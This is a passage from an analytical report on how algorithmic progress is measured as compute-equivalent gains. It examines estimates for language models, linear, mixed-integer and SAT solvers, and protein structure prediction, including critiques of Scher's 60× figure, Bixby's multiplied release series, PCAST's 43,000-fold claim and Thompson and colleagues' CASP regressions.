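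Some developers may tune their models for well-known benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on tests whose results developers publicize than on other tests. The difference was not statistically significant, but at a k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling compute. If tuning became more common over time, part of the measured progress would be spurious.

The calculation also requires each model's training compute, which many leading developers keep secret. Outside estimates usually cover only pretraining, but benchmark scores also reflect later training, so leaving out the compute used for it makes the algorithms look better than they are.

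### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

Estimates of algorithmic progress can describe either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the highest capability developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated the first of these for models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each threshold on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

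| Threshold | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16× |
| 10 | 70× |
| 15 | 11× |
| 20 | 9× |
| 25 | 210× |
| 30 | 17× |
| 35 | 26× |
| 40 | 17× |
| 45 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2× |
| 55 | 11× |
| 60 | 6× |

Scher averaged the logarithms of these rates, with weights chosen by judgment and no weight on the last three thresholds. The result was a 57-fold reduction per year, rounded to "60×" in the title, while the median was 16-fold.

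The average is 57 largely because of the threshold of 45, where the line covers less than seven months. Without that threshold, the same weights give about 25. The median summarizes such scattered results better. Scher's own overall estimate was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, replied that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and got an average of 44 and a median of 16. Shah accepted that this refuted the claim but still thought the method overstated catch-up progress. Developers may have tuned later models for the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Reasoning models also use more run-time compute to reach their scores. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 times per year, a common reading of the perplexity estimates,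 was too low for catch-up.

Scher's comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models illustrates the run-time problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 46 times per year. But it generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the whole saving, because the two models performed about equally before they were trained to follow instructions or reason.

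Scher and Shah disagreed less about the future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and Shah predicted about a thirteenth. Such forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index over time. A joint scale can include new tests more easily.

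In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured both kinds of progress on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They collected the scores and training compute of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, then regressed the log-odds of each model's score on its compute, release period and developer.

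Between the first and last periods, improvements shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold per year. On a harder mathematics test, the shared gain over the same time was 11-fold.

The compute needed to match an earlier model's score fell faster. The least compute needed to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold among major developers, and 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. The first model passed this threshold in January 2023, so these reductions took at most 26 months, which means the compute needed fell by factors of at least 6 and 63 per year, respectively.

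Part of this difference is statistical. Mertens and colleagues found that model efficiency varied 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, even after allowing for developer and release date. With so much variation, the lowest compute on record tends to fall as developers release more models, even if the typical model does not improve. Scher's method and the direct matching in the Rosetta Stone paper share this bias because they also rely on record-setting models.

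At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute, because GPT-4 was already available and much stronger when Llama 2 came out. Starting from GPT-4 would show far less growth in compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, helps explain why catching up is easier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an older model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. This would usually be counted as a 33-fold saving, but there is no saving if the compute used to train BERT is included.

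Distillation also makes compute-equivalent gain a poor guide to effective compute. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a developer might distil a nearly equal model with 3 × 10²³. Spending 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation would not produce a model with 33 times the original's effective compute, because there would be no stronger model to learn from. The main estimate in the Rosetta Stone paper excludes known distilled models for a similar reason, although including them only changes it from about 6 to 5. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remain in the data.

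### Why the estimates exceed those from perplexity

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute a language model needs to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times per year. The estimates from benchmarks are mostly higher, but they also cover later years and more kinds of improvement.

The clearest difference is that perplexity largely misses gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's review estimates that early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as roughly 10 times the compute would have. Spread over two years, that improvement alone would multiply the yearly rate of algorithmic progress by about 3.

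Better data also affects the two measures differently. Developers can choose or generate training text that resembles benchmark tasks, which may do little to help models predict ordinary web text. Such data would also help explain how progress could be so fast without a comparable change in model design. Progress of 10 times per year would produce a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI considers hard to attribute to architecture alone.

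Its author's best guess is nevertheless 10 times per year once all training compute is counted, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. One comparison in the review implies a lower gain of 2 to 5 times per year, because gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on a knowledge benchmark with about the same training compute.

Other reports use different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times per year, from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources give halving times of 6 to 8 months. But one covers pretraining, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is an estimate of run-time efficiency based on prices, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one rate.

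The choice strongly affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates into a rate of about 2.5 times per year and simulates whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. Research keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

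### Adding chess engines, image classifiers and solvers

The same method could not put chess engines and language models on one scale using their existing scores, because they have no tests in common. Adding 10 units to the capability of every chess engine and the difficulty of every chess test would leave the predictions just as accurate. Each unconnected field would need its own zero and unit.

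The format of the scores is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the index leaves out Elo-style benchmarks because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Chess and solver results can be expressed in that range, as an engine's expected score against a fixed opponent or the fraction of a problem set that a solver finishes within an hour. Elo is itself a logistic model, with the opponent's rating in place of the test's difficulty.

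General-purpose models could provide the missing connection, since they can play chess, classify images and attempt logic problems, but the assumption of a single ability would then fail. Stockfish plays chess far better than any language model but cannot answer questions about history. It would rank above every language model on a scale based on chess results and near the bottom on one based on a broad set of tests. Epoch AI warns that even highly specialized language models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. The index also requires at least four benchmark results that are neither very low nor very high, which a chess engine could not supply.

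Comparing compute-equivalent gains does not require a common capability scale, because the units cancel out within each field.

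## Optimization and SAT solvers: runtime speedups and problems nobody could solve before

Solvers seem to need no conversion at all, because researchers already measure them by runtime. On the same computer, a solver that finishes in half the time performs about half as many operations, so a twofold speedup is a compute-equivalent gain of 2. (This is run-time compute, since traditional solvers need no training.) There are three main kinds of problem:

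- A linear program asks for the cheapest or most profitable plan when all costs and limits are linear, such as how much of each fuel a refinery should make.
- A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send.
- A satisfiability (SAT) problem asks whether any choice of true or false for its variables makes a logical formula true.

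When two solvers both finish a problem, their answers are equally good, so comparing their runtimes directly gives the saving at fixed performance, without a conversion rate like the one for Elo.

A fall in runtime overstates the fall in compute when the newer solver uses more processors. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear program with 29 million variables that no software could solve when it became public in 2008. In 2009, a solver running eight parallel threads finished it in 139 days. About ten years later, newer software took 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 processor cores. The runtime fell 200-fold, but if both runs kept all their cores busy, the total processor time fell only 18-fold. Part of that 18-fold reduction came from memory, because the first run had to keep its data on disk.

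### How one timeout changes the average

Speedups vary greatly from problem to problem, so testers have to average them. Suppose an old and a new solver try five problems on the same computer:

| Problem | Old solver | New solver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| B | 100 s | 20 s | 5 |
| C | 100 s | 10 s | 10 |
| D | 1,000 s | 50 s | 20 |
| E | does not finish | 10 s | unknown |

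For problem E, testers often enter the time limit as the old solver's runtime, and some multiply it by a penalty. The average speedup then depends on the limit, the penalty and the kind of average:

| Treatment of problem E | Geometric mean of speedups | Arithmetic mean of speedups | Ratio of total runtimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.7 | 9.3 | 14 |
| One-hour limit | 15 | 79 | 51 |
| One-hour limit, tenfold penalty | 24 | 727 | 392 |
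| 24-hour limit | 28 | 1,735 | 922 |

The geometric mean changes least, but a tenfold penalty for timeouts still multiplies it by 10^u, where u is the share of problems on which the old solver times out. That is a factor of 1.6 when one problem in five times out and a factor of 4 when three in five do.

The arithmetic mean can also make each of two solvers look faster than the other. If a new solver is twice as fast as the old one on one problem and half as fast on another, its mean speedup is 1.25, but so is the old solver's mean speedup over the new one. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

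Hans Mittelmann, who runs well-known public solver benchmarks, averages runtimes with a shifted geometric mean. This adds a constant to every runtime so that differences of a second or two on easy problems don't dominate the average. According to *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023), the constant is 10 seconds, and the results separately list the number of problems solved.

The measured speedup also depends on the choice of problems. Koch and colleagues point out that discarding more of the easy ones raises it. People also tend to add a problem to a collection because it was hard for some solver, while practitioners avoid writing models that no current solver can handle. Developers tune new solvers on the standard collections, which probably makes progress look faster than it is.

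### Twenty years of linear and mixed-integer programming

Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. They used these "virtual best" solvers because commercial solvers with the same average speed can differ 1,000-fold on a single problem.

The comparison included only problems that both old and new solvers could solve within 24 hours, which left 56 of 60 linear programs and 105 of 339 mixed-integer programs. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on the linear programs and 50 times as fast on the mixed-integer ones.

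To measure hardware progress, they ran the same old code on a Pentium III and on the modern computer. One algorithm ran 21 times as fast on average on the modern computer, with a range of 16 to 47, and another ran 20 times as fast. The second speedup halved when other work kept the remaining cores busy. With a hardware factor of 20, the total speedup from hardware and algorithms is about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer programs.

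| Source of progress | Speedup over about 20 years | Halving time of runtime (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming software | 9× | 76 |
| Mixed-integer programming software | 50× | 43 |
| Hardware | 20× | 56 |

The two software factors are inexact measures of savings in operations. The new solvers could use up to eight threads, while most of the old ones used one, so some of the new solvers' speed comes from extra cores. The old programs also cannot use many features of modern processors, so they run slower than the same algorithms would in up-to-date code.

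Mixed-integer solvers improved more because newer versions avoid most of the search. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. If the answer includes 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and continues until it can rule out every remaining branch. Preparing the problem better and adding constraints that cut off fractional answers can make most branches unnecessary. On one problem, the old software examined 28,354 branches and took 32 hours on the Pentium III, while the new software needed no branching and took under 3 seconds on the modern computer. On another problem, where the number of branches fell by just over half, the total speedup was only 57-fold.

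### Problems the old solvers never finish

The factor of 50 leaves out most of the progress. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 mixed-integer programs, 149 could not be solved by any old solver, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these.

Koch and colleagues show what happens to the average speedup on this collection if unsolved problems count at the time limit or at a multiple of it:

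| Penalty for an unsolved problem | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37× | 335× |
| 10 times the limit | 226× | 1,647× |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 8,125× |

The figures without a penalty are still useful as lower bounds. An old solver that fails at the 24-hour limit would need more than 24 hours, so the true average speedup on these problems is at least 335. The penalized figures could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how far past the limit the old solvers would have to run.

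More time would probably not have helped the old solvers much. They solved only 14 problems between the 2-hour and 24-hour marks, or about four for each doubling of compute. At that rate, solving the other 149 would take almost 40 more doublings, which is several hundred billion times as much compute. This extrapolation is very crude, but it suggests that the speedups missing from the average are far larger than 50.

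Some speedups are infinite because the older method never solves the problem. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives an example that amounts to maximizing x + y, where x and y are integers and 2x + 2y is at most 1. The answer is 0. Without the integer requirement, x + y can reach 1/2, and however often a solver splits the problem, some branch still allows 1/2, so plain branching never finishes. A modern solver uses the fact that x + y must be an integer, rounds the limit of 1/2 down to 0 and stops.

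Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the speedup on problems that both generations of solvers can solve and, separately, the share of problems that only the new generation can solve. This is similar to reporting the compute saving of image classifiers at a mid-range accuracy separately from the rise in the highest accuracy achieved. But even that share of problems depends on which ones the collection includes. Koch and colleagues excluded problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, and five problems from the 2003 edition of MIPLIB remained unsolved despite substantial effort.

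### A series made by multiplying releases

Much larger figures come from the mathematician Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX and later led its competitor Gurobi. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer programs. All runs used identical computers and a limit of 30,000 seconds. The calculation had three steps:

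1. For each pair of consecutive versions, keep the problems that at least one of the two solved.
2. Take the geometric mean of the speedups, using the time limit where one version failed.
3. Multiply the results for all eleven pairs.

The product is over 29,000. But Koch and colleagues report that when Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions directly, also with a limit of 30,000 seconds, the mean speedup was only 67.9. Runtimes halved every 13 months by Bixby's figure and every 32 months by Lodi's.

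Much of the gap probably comes from the first step. Suppose three versions of a solver have a limit of 10,000 seconds per problem. They take 1,000, 10 and 10 seconds on problem P. On problem Q, the first two time out and the third takes 100 seconds.

- From the first version to the second, only P counts, because neither version solves Q. The speedup is 100.
- From the second to the third, both problems count, with speedups of 1 and 100. The geometric mean is 10.
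- The product is 1,000, but a direct comparison of the first and third versions gives 100 on both problems.

If every step used the same problems, the product would equal the direct result. Problems that neither version solves would each count as a speedup of 1, so leaving them out raises the average at each step.

Lodi's figure is also a poor estimate of the true speedup, because the time limit lowers it. A problem that the newest version solves in 10 seconds cannot show a speedup of more than 3,000 times, however long the first version would have needed. Bixby calls the product a projected improvement, which is fair, because nobody measured that speedup on a fixed set of problems.

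Hernandez and Brown extended the series to 21 years and found that speed doubled every 13 months, while hardware became about 1,500 times as fast through Moore's law. That doubling rate implies a speedup of several hundred thousand times, which matches Bixby's product of 29,000 multiplied by a further 16.2 for later versions of Gurobi. Hernandez and Brown describe the measure as the total time spent on all the problems, but that can't be right. Runtimes were capped at 30,000 seconds, so the total could fall that far only if the newest solver averaged less than a tenth of a second per problem. They also note that Bixby had a commercial incentive to show fast progress.

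Other estimates for the same solvers also vary. Bixby's 2015 slides put the gain since 1991 at over 1.1 million-fold, while *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015. Hvattum, Løkketangen and Glover report two estimates of the gain from CPLEX 6.5 to CPLEX 11, about 30-fold and 7.47-fold.

The series also dates improvements by when they were released rather than when they were invented. The largest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers systematically added ideas that researchers had published over the previous thirty years. A series based on publication dates would spread much of this gain over earlier decades.

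### What the 43,000-fold claim rests on

The best-known claim about algorithmic progress comes from PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's council of science advisers. *algorithms vs moores law* (2015), a post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes the passage. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000.

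The figures match a test in Bixby's slides. Starting in November 2002, Bixby ran three versions of CPLEX on one linear program, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4:

| Version | Runtime | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1× |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480× |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500× |

The software speedup was therefore measured, but on only one problem. The 82-year figure is the 29.8 days multiplied by the hardware factor of 1,000. Nobody solved the problem on a 1988 computer, which probably would not have had enough memory.

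The production-planning problem is also far from typical. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) reports an average algorithmic speedup of 3,300-fold for linear programs from 1988 to 2004, about a thirteenth of the gain on that problem. The same slides put the speedup from machines over that period at 1,600-fold.

The period is unusual too. A 43,500-fold speedup in 15 years means runtime halved about every 12 months. But Bixby reports no significant algorithmic improvement in linear programming from 2004 to about 2015, followed by a roughly threefold improvement on large problems by 2022. Extrapolating the earlier rate from 2004 to 2015 would have predicted another gain of about 2,000-fold.

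### Speedups grow with the size of the problem

The production-planning problem was large, and large problems tend to benefit most from better algorithms. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bixby in which solving linear programs became 2.3 times as fast on average between 1997 and 2001, but over 20 times as fast for those with more than 500,000 constraints.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticized PCAST for generalizing from a single example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if, in the worst case, its number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms.

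One family of algorithms finds the stored item closest to a given one. Checking every item takes about n steps, while a better method takes a number proportional to log n. This single improvement therefore gives a speedup of about n/log₂n, which is 15 for 100 items and almost 4 million for 100 million items.

Sherry and Thompson repeated the calculation for 110 families and compared the yearly improvement with that of computer chips.

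| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improves faster than hardware only for problem sizes above about a trillion. Nearly half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% per year. In many of the fastest-improving families, the first algorithm took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. The speedup in these cases has no upper limit, because it grows with the size of the problem.

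This method misses most of the progress in practical solvers. Koch and colleagues say that theoretical progress in linear programming has been quite limited, yet the software became 9 times as fast. Solvers for SAT and mixed-integer programs can still take exponentially long in the worst case, but they have become much better at the problems people want to solve, and only tests on real problems can measure that improvement.

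### The time leap test for SAT solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran such a test on 200 SAT problems, comparing a team of new solvers on a 1999 computer with a team of old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. They also ran the remaining combinations, so readers can see how software and hardware work together.

| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
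|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better individually, solving an average of 94 problems against 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Each team solved 124 problems in total, counting any problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that software has mattered at least as much as hardware.

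The tie also gives a compute-equivalent gain. Solving 124 problems in the time allowed took either the new solvers or the new computer, so at this level of performance, better software was equivalent to 20 years of faster hardware. Fichte and colleagues don't report how much faster the new computer is. If it was around 20 times faster, as in the tests by Koch and colleagues, the compute-equivalent gain was also around 20.

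Improving software and hardware together also produced a larger gain than the two improvements did separately. The old solvers on the old computer solved 87 problems. Replacing only the solvers added 37, and replacing only the computer also added 37. Replacing both added 111, which is 37 more than the two separate gains combined. The new solvers' lead over the old ones was therefore twice as large on the new computer as on the old one. This may be partly because developers tune their solvers for current machines. MapleSAT solved the most problems on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one.

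Different problems could easily have broken the tie. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older collection because it was too easy for modern solvers, and avoided some recent problems because they were too large for the 1999 computer. Those large problems would have put the new solvers, which had to run on that computer, at a disadvantage.

The test also leaves out an earlier breakthrough, because every solver in it already used conflict-driven clause learning. With this technique, a solver that reaches a contradiction works out which choices caused it and adds a rule against repeating them. Donald Knuth has written solvers with and without clause learning in a uniform style, and Fichte and colleagues tested these too. On the 2019 computer, the version with clause learning solved 98 problems and a simple backtracking version solved 4. When a program simplified each problem first, they solved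 104 and 45, so the measured value of clause learning depends heavily on what else the solver does.

### Recent solvers and graphics processors

Newer surveys still report rapid progress. *Last fifty years of integer linear programming* (2025) reports that solvers can now find the best solution in seconds for some problems they could not solve ten years earlier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including gains from faster hardware.

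The lower end of this range agrees with Koch and colleagues' total of 1,000, but the upper end, a million, is hard to reconcile with their data. Dividing a million by a hardware factor of 20 leaves 50,000 for software, six times even their most heavily penalized average. Faster hardware since 2020 could explain some of the gap, but such a wide range probably also reflects different ways of counting unsolved problems.

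The main change in hardware is the use of graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple operations in parallel. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used them, because GPUs work best on dense tables of numbers and the tables in optimization problems are mostly zeros. The 2026 survey says the growing use of GPUs for linear programs is a source of continuing progress, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* also lists GPU acceleration among the main recent advances.

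GPUs make runtime a much worse measure of compute. Suppose a GPU performs 50 times as many operations per second as an ordinary processor, and a new method on the GPU finishes 10 times sooner than the old method on the processor. The new method uses five times as many operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1/5, although its speedup is 10. The new method is still valuable, because the old one may not be able to use a GPU. But a speedup measured across different hardware cannot be used to compare algorithms until someone counts the operations or runs both methods on the same machine.

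## Protein structure prediction: a score with almost no compute data behind it

Performance in protein structure prediction is unusually well documented, but few developers have published how many operations their systems use. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years to predict these shapes from the sequence of residues, in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

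### How CASP scores a prediction

The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined, or soon will, but have not made public. Groups submit up to five predictions per protein, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. In the 2024 round, CASP16, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 predictions (CASP, 2026). Some targets resemble a protein of known structure, which predictors can use as a template. The rest, called free-modelling targets, have no such template.

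The main score, GDT_TS, takes three steps:

1. Superimpose the predicted structure on the experimental one so that as many residues as possible lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and note the percentage.
2. Do the same for distances of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms.
3. Average the four percentages.

If 40, 60, 80 and 100% of residues fall within the four distances, the score is 70. Finding the best superposition is a hard computation. According to *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve*, the standard program's quick estimates differ from the true score in about 10% of cases.

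The highest practical GDT_TS score is slightly below 100 because proteins are flexible. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016) compared structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal. Most scored between 98.9 and 99.5 against each other, so even a perfect prediction of one might lose a point against another. The paper also estimated that the target protein's flexibility gives a prediction's score a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points for structures determined with X-rays and 1.23 for those determined by nuclear magnetic resonance.

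A larger problem for measuring progress is that every round has new targets. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, used GDT_HA, a stricter score that halves the distance cutoffs. The best group's average rose from 71.6 in 2022 to 77.4 in 2024. But the average for ColabFold, a public prediction program entered in both rounds with only modest updates, also rose, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the targets had probably become easier. When Yuan and colleagues matched targets of similar difficulty, the best predictions averaged 80.80 in 2022 and 81.01 in 2024, a difference far from significant.

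### Five systems from 200 papers

Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 CASP papers and could extract compute figures for only five systems, including Google DeepMind's neural networks AlphaFold1 and AlphaFold2. They estimated AlphaFold1's compute by multiplying that of a similar system by four, and warned that the result might miss much of the training.

Their regression on free-modelling scores gives

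GDT_TS = 1.11 + 6.69 × log₁₀(compute)

with compute in billions of operations. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore goes with 6.7 more points, with a standard error of 1.5. A 20-point gain corresponds to 10^(20/6.69), or about 1,000 times the compute.

With only five systems, that factor is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.0 to 11.4 points, so 20 points could correspond to between about 60 times and 9 billion times the compute. The interval does not account for errors in the compute figures or differences in difficulty between rounds, which could shift a system's score by several points.

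The line also cannot continue for long, because it reaches a score of 100 at about 50 times 1.2 × 10²² operations, the largest compute figure that Thompson and colleagues give.

The growth of compute is even less certain than its effect. Thompson and colleagues put it at fourfold per year in their text and about 2.5-fold per year in a table, where the standard error is so large that the data are consistent with no growth. They give the range of compute among the five systems as 100,000-fold in one place and 58,000-fold in another, while their totals for 2015 and 2021 differ by a factor of 29,000.

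### The same method with more compute

An appendix to the same paper describes a more direct test. Rosetta@home, a project of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, predicts structures on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers. Its researchers kept the method fixed and increased the compute by generating more candidate structures for each protein.

Thompson and colleagues write that each tenfold increase in compute improved performance by 3% on hard targets, 8% on medium ones and 6% on easy ones. But their table gives slopes of 0.003, 0.008 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, or only 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 points out of 100.

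The table's other figures show that its slopes are right. In a regression with one variable, the F statistic equals (slope/standard error)². For the medium targets, the slope is 0.008 and F is 43.1, so the standard error should be 0.008/√43.1, or about 0.0012, which matches the printed 0.001. A slope of 0.08 would need a standard error of 0.012. The slopes for the hard and easy targets pass the same check. The percentages are also wrong if read as relative gains, since 0.008 is only about 1% of the medium targets' starting score of 0.656.

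The error makes the two analyses seem consistent. Gains of 3 to 8 points per tenfold increase would fit the five-system slope of 6.7, but the correct gains are 8 to 22 times smaller than 6.7. Thompson and colleagues present the appendix as strong support for the role of computing power.

| Source of the slope | Points per tenfold increase | Compute worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Five systems, free modelling | 6.7 | 1,000× |
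| Rosetta@home, medium targets | 0.8 | 10²⁵× |
| Rosetta@home, easy targets | 0.6 | 10³³× |
| Rosetta@home, hard targets | 0.3 | 10⁶⁷× |

The hard targets are the closest match to the five-system regression, because both use free modelling. Their exponent could be anywhere from 57 to 80 just from rounding in the published slope.

Compute accounts for 77 to 97% of the variation in the Rosetta@home scores, even though the gains are tiny. Thompson and colleagues note that this is unsurprising because nothing else was changing.

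### Why the slopes differ

The systems in the five-point regression differ in method as well as in compute. Its slope is therefore the sum of two effects:

slope = a + b

Here a is the gain from ten times the compute with the same method, and b is the gain from the improvements in method that typically came with ten times the compute. If a were 0.3 to 0.8 for every system, as it was for Rosetta, b would be about 6, and new methods would account for roughly nine-tenths or more of the slope.

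That is only a rough guide, because a probably differs between systems. Rosetta@home used its extra compute to generate candidates, whereas AlphaFold2 needed a lot of compute for training, which may bring larger returns. The new methods also depended on having more compute.

They also repeated the regression on the changes from one system to the next, to check that they were not just comparing two rising trends. The slope rose slightly, to 7.5 points, but this check cannot separate the effects of compute and method if both changed in the same step. Taken literally, the result means that the new methods in these five systems contributed nothing by themselves, since it predicts that a new system with no extra compute would score 1.8 points lower than its predecessor, with a standard error of 3.6.

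Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments in each field rather than on the regressions. In one such experiment, the Rosetta@home test for proteins, more compute improved predictions, but by far less than the regression implies.

### When no amount of compute is enough

The factors of 10²⁵ and more are not realistic estimates of how much more compute Rosetta would need, because they extend the line twenty or more orders of magnitude beyond the tested range with no evidence to support it. The standard errors imply that compute varied only about 500-fold in the test, assuming the ten data points for each difficulty level were evenly spaced on a log scale.

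The gain is better described as having no finite compute equivalent. A method like Rosetta generates many candidate structures and uses a scoring function to choose among them. More compute produces more candidates but does not improve the scoring function. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a moderate-sized protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Even a computer that could try them all would return the one with the best score, which may be wrong.

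An old chess engine could in principle catch up with newer ones by searching every line to the end, because the rules determine who has won. An old protein predictor has no such guarantee, and its accuracy should level off where its scoring function can no longer distinguish good structures from slightly worse ones.

The Rosetta@home scores were still rising slowly, so the data do not show this levelling off directly. But they give no reason to think the old method could have reached AlphaFold2's accuracy. For a 20-point gain of this kind, the 1,000-fold figure is how much more compute the newer systems used, not how much the old method would have needed.

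### Systems since AlphaFold2

AlphaFold2 won CASP14 in 2020. According to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, its z-score for GDT_TS was two to three times that of the next groups. A z-score measures how far a group scored above the average entrant in the same round, so it cannot be converted into compute.

A better estimate of the slope would need systems with known training compute and clearly different scores on the same proteins. Scores in recent CASP rounds rarely differ that much. Yuan and colleagues found that for every target in CASP16, at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly. Most groups used AlphaFold2, its successor AlphaFold3, or both, and groups that share a network also share its training compute, so they add few independent data points.

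*Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* (Liu, Neupane and Cheng, 2025) compared AlphaFold2 with the public AlphaFold3 server on 12 single-chain proteins from CASP16. AlphaFold2 averaged 82.5 and AlphaFold3 averaged 83.0. A half-point difference on 12 proteins is too small to determine a slope, however much compute each network took to train.

The 2026 round, CASP17, will be hard to add to the series. CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024 and moved the contest towards difficult cases, such as membrane proteins and proteins with few known relatives. A change in average scores will therefore partly reflect the new targets. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the system that came first for single proteins. The system runs several prediction programs in parallel on an exascale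 supercomputer and selects among their results. The report gives the system's rankings but not its scores or how much compute it used.

There may also be little progress left to make on the original problem. In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that AlphaFold had largely accomplished the task it was built for.

### What more samples add

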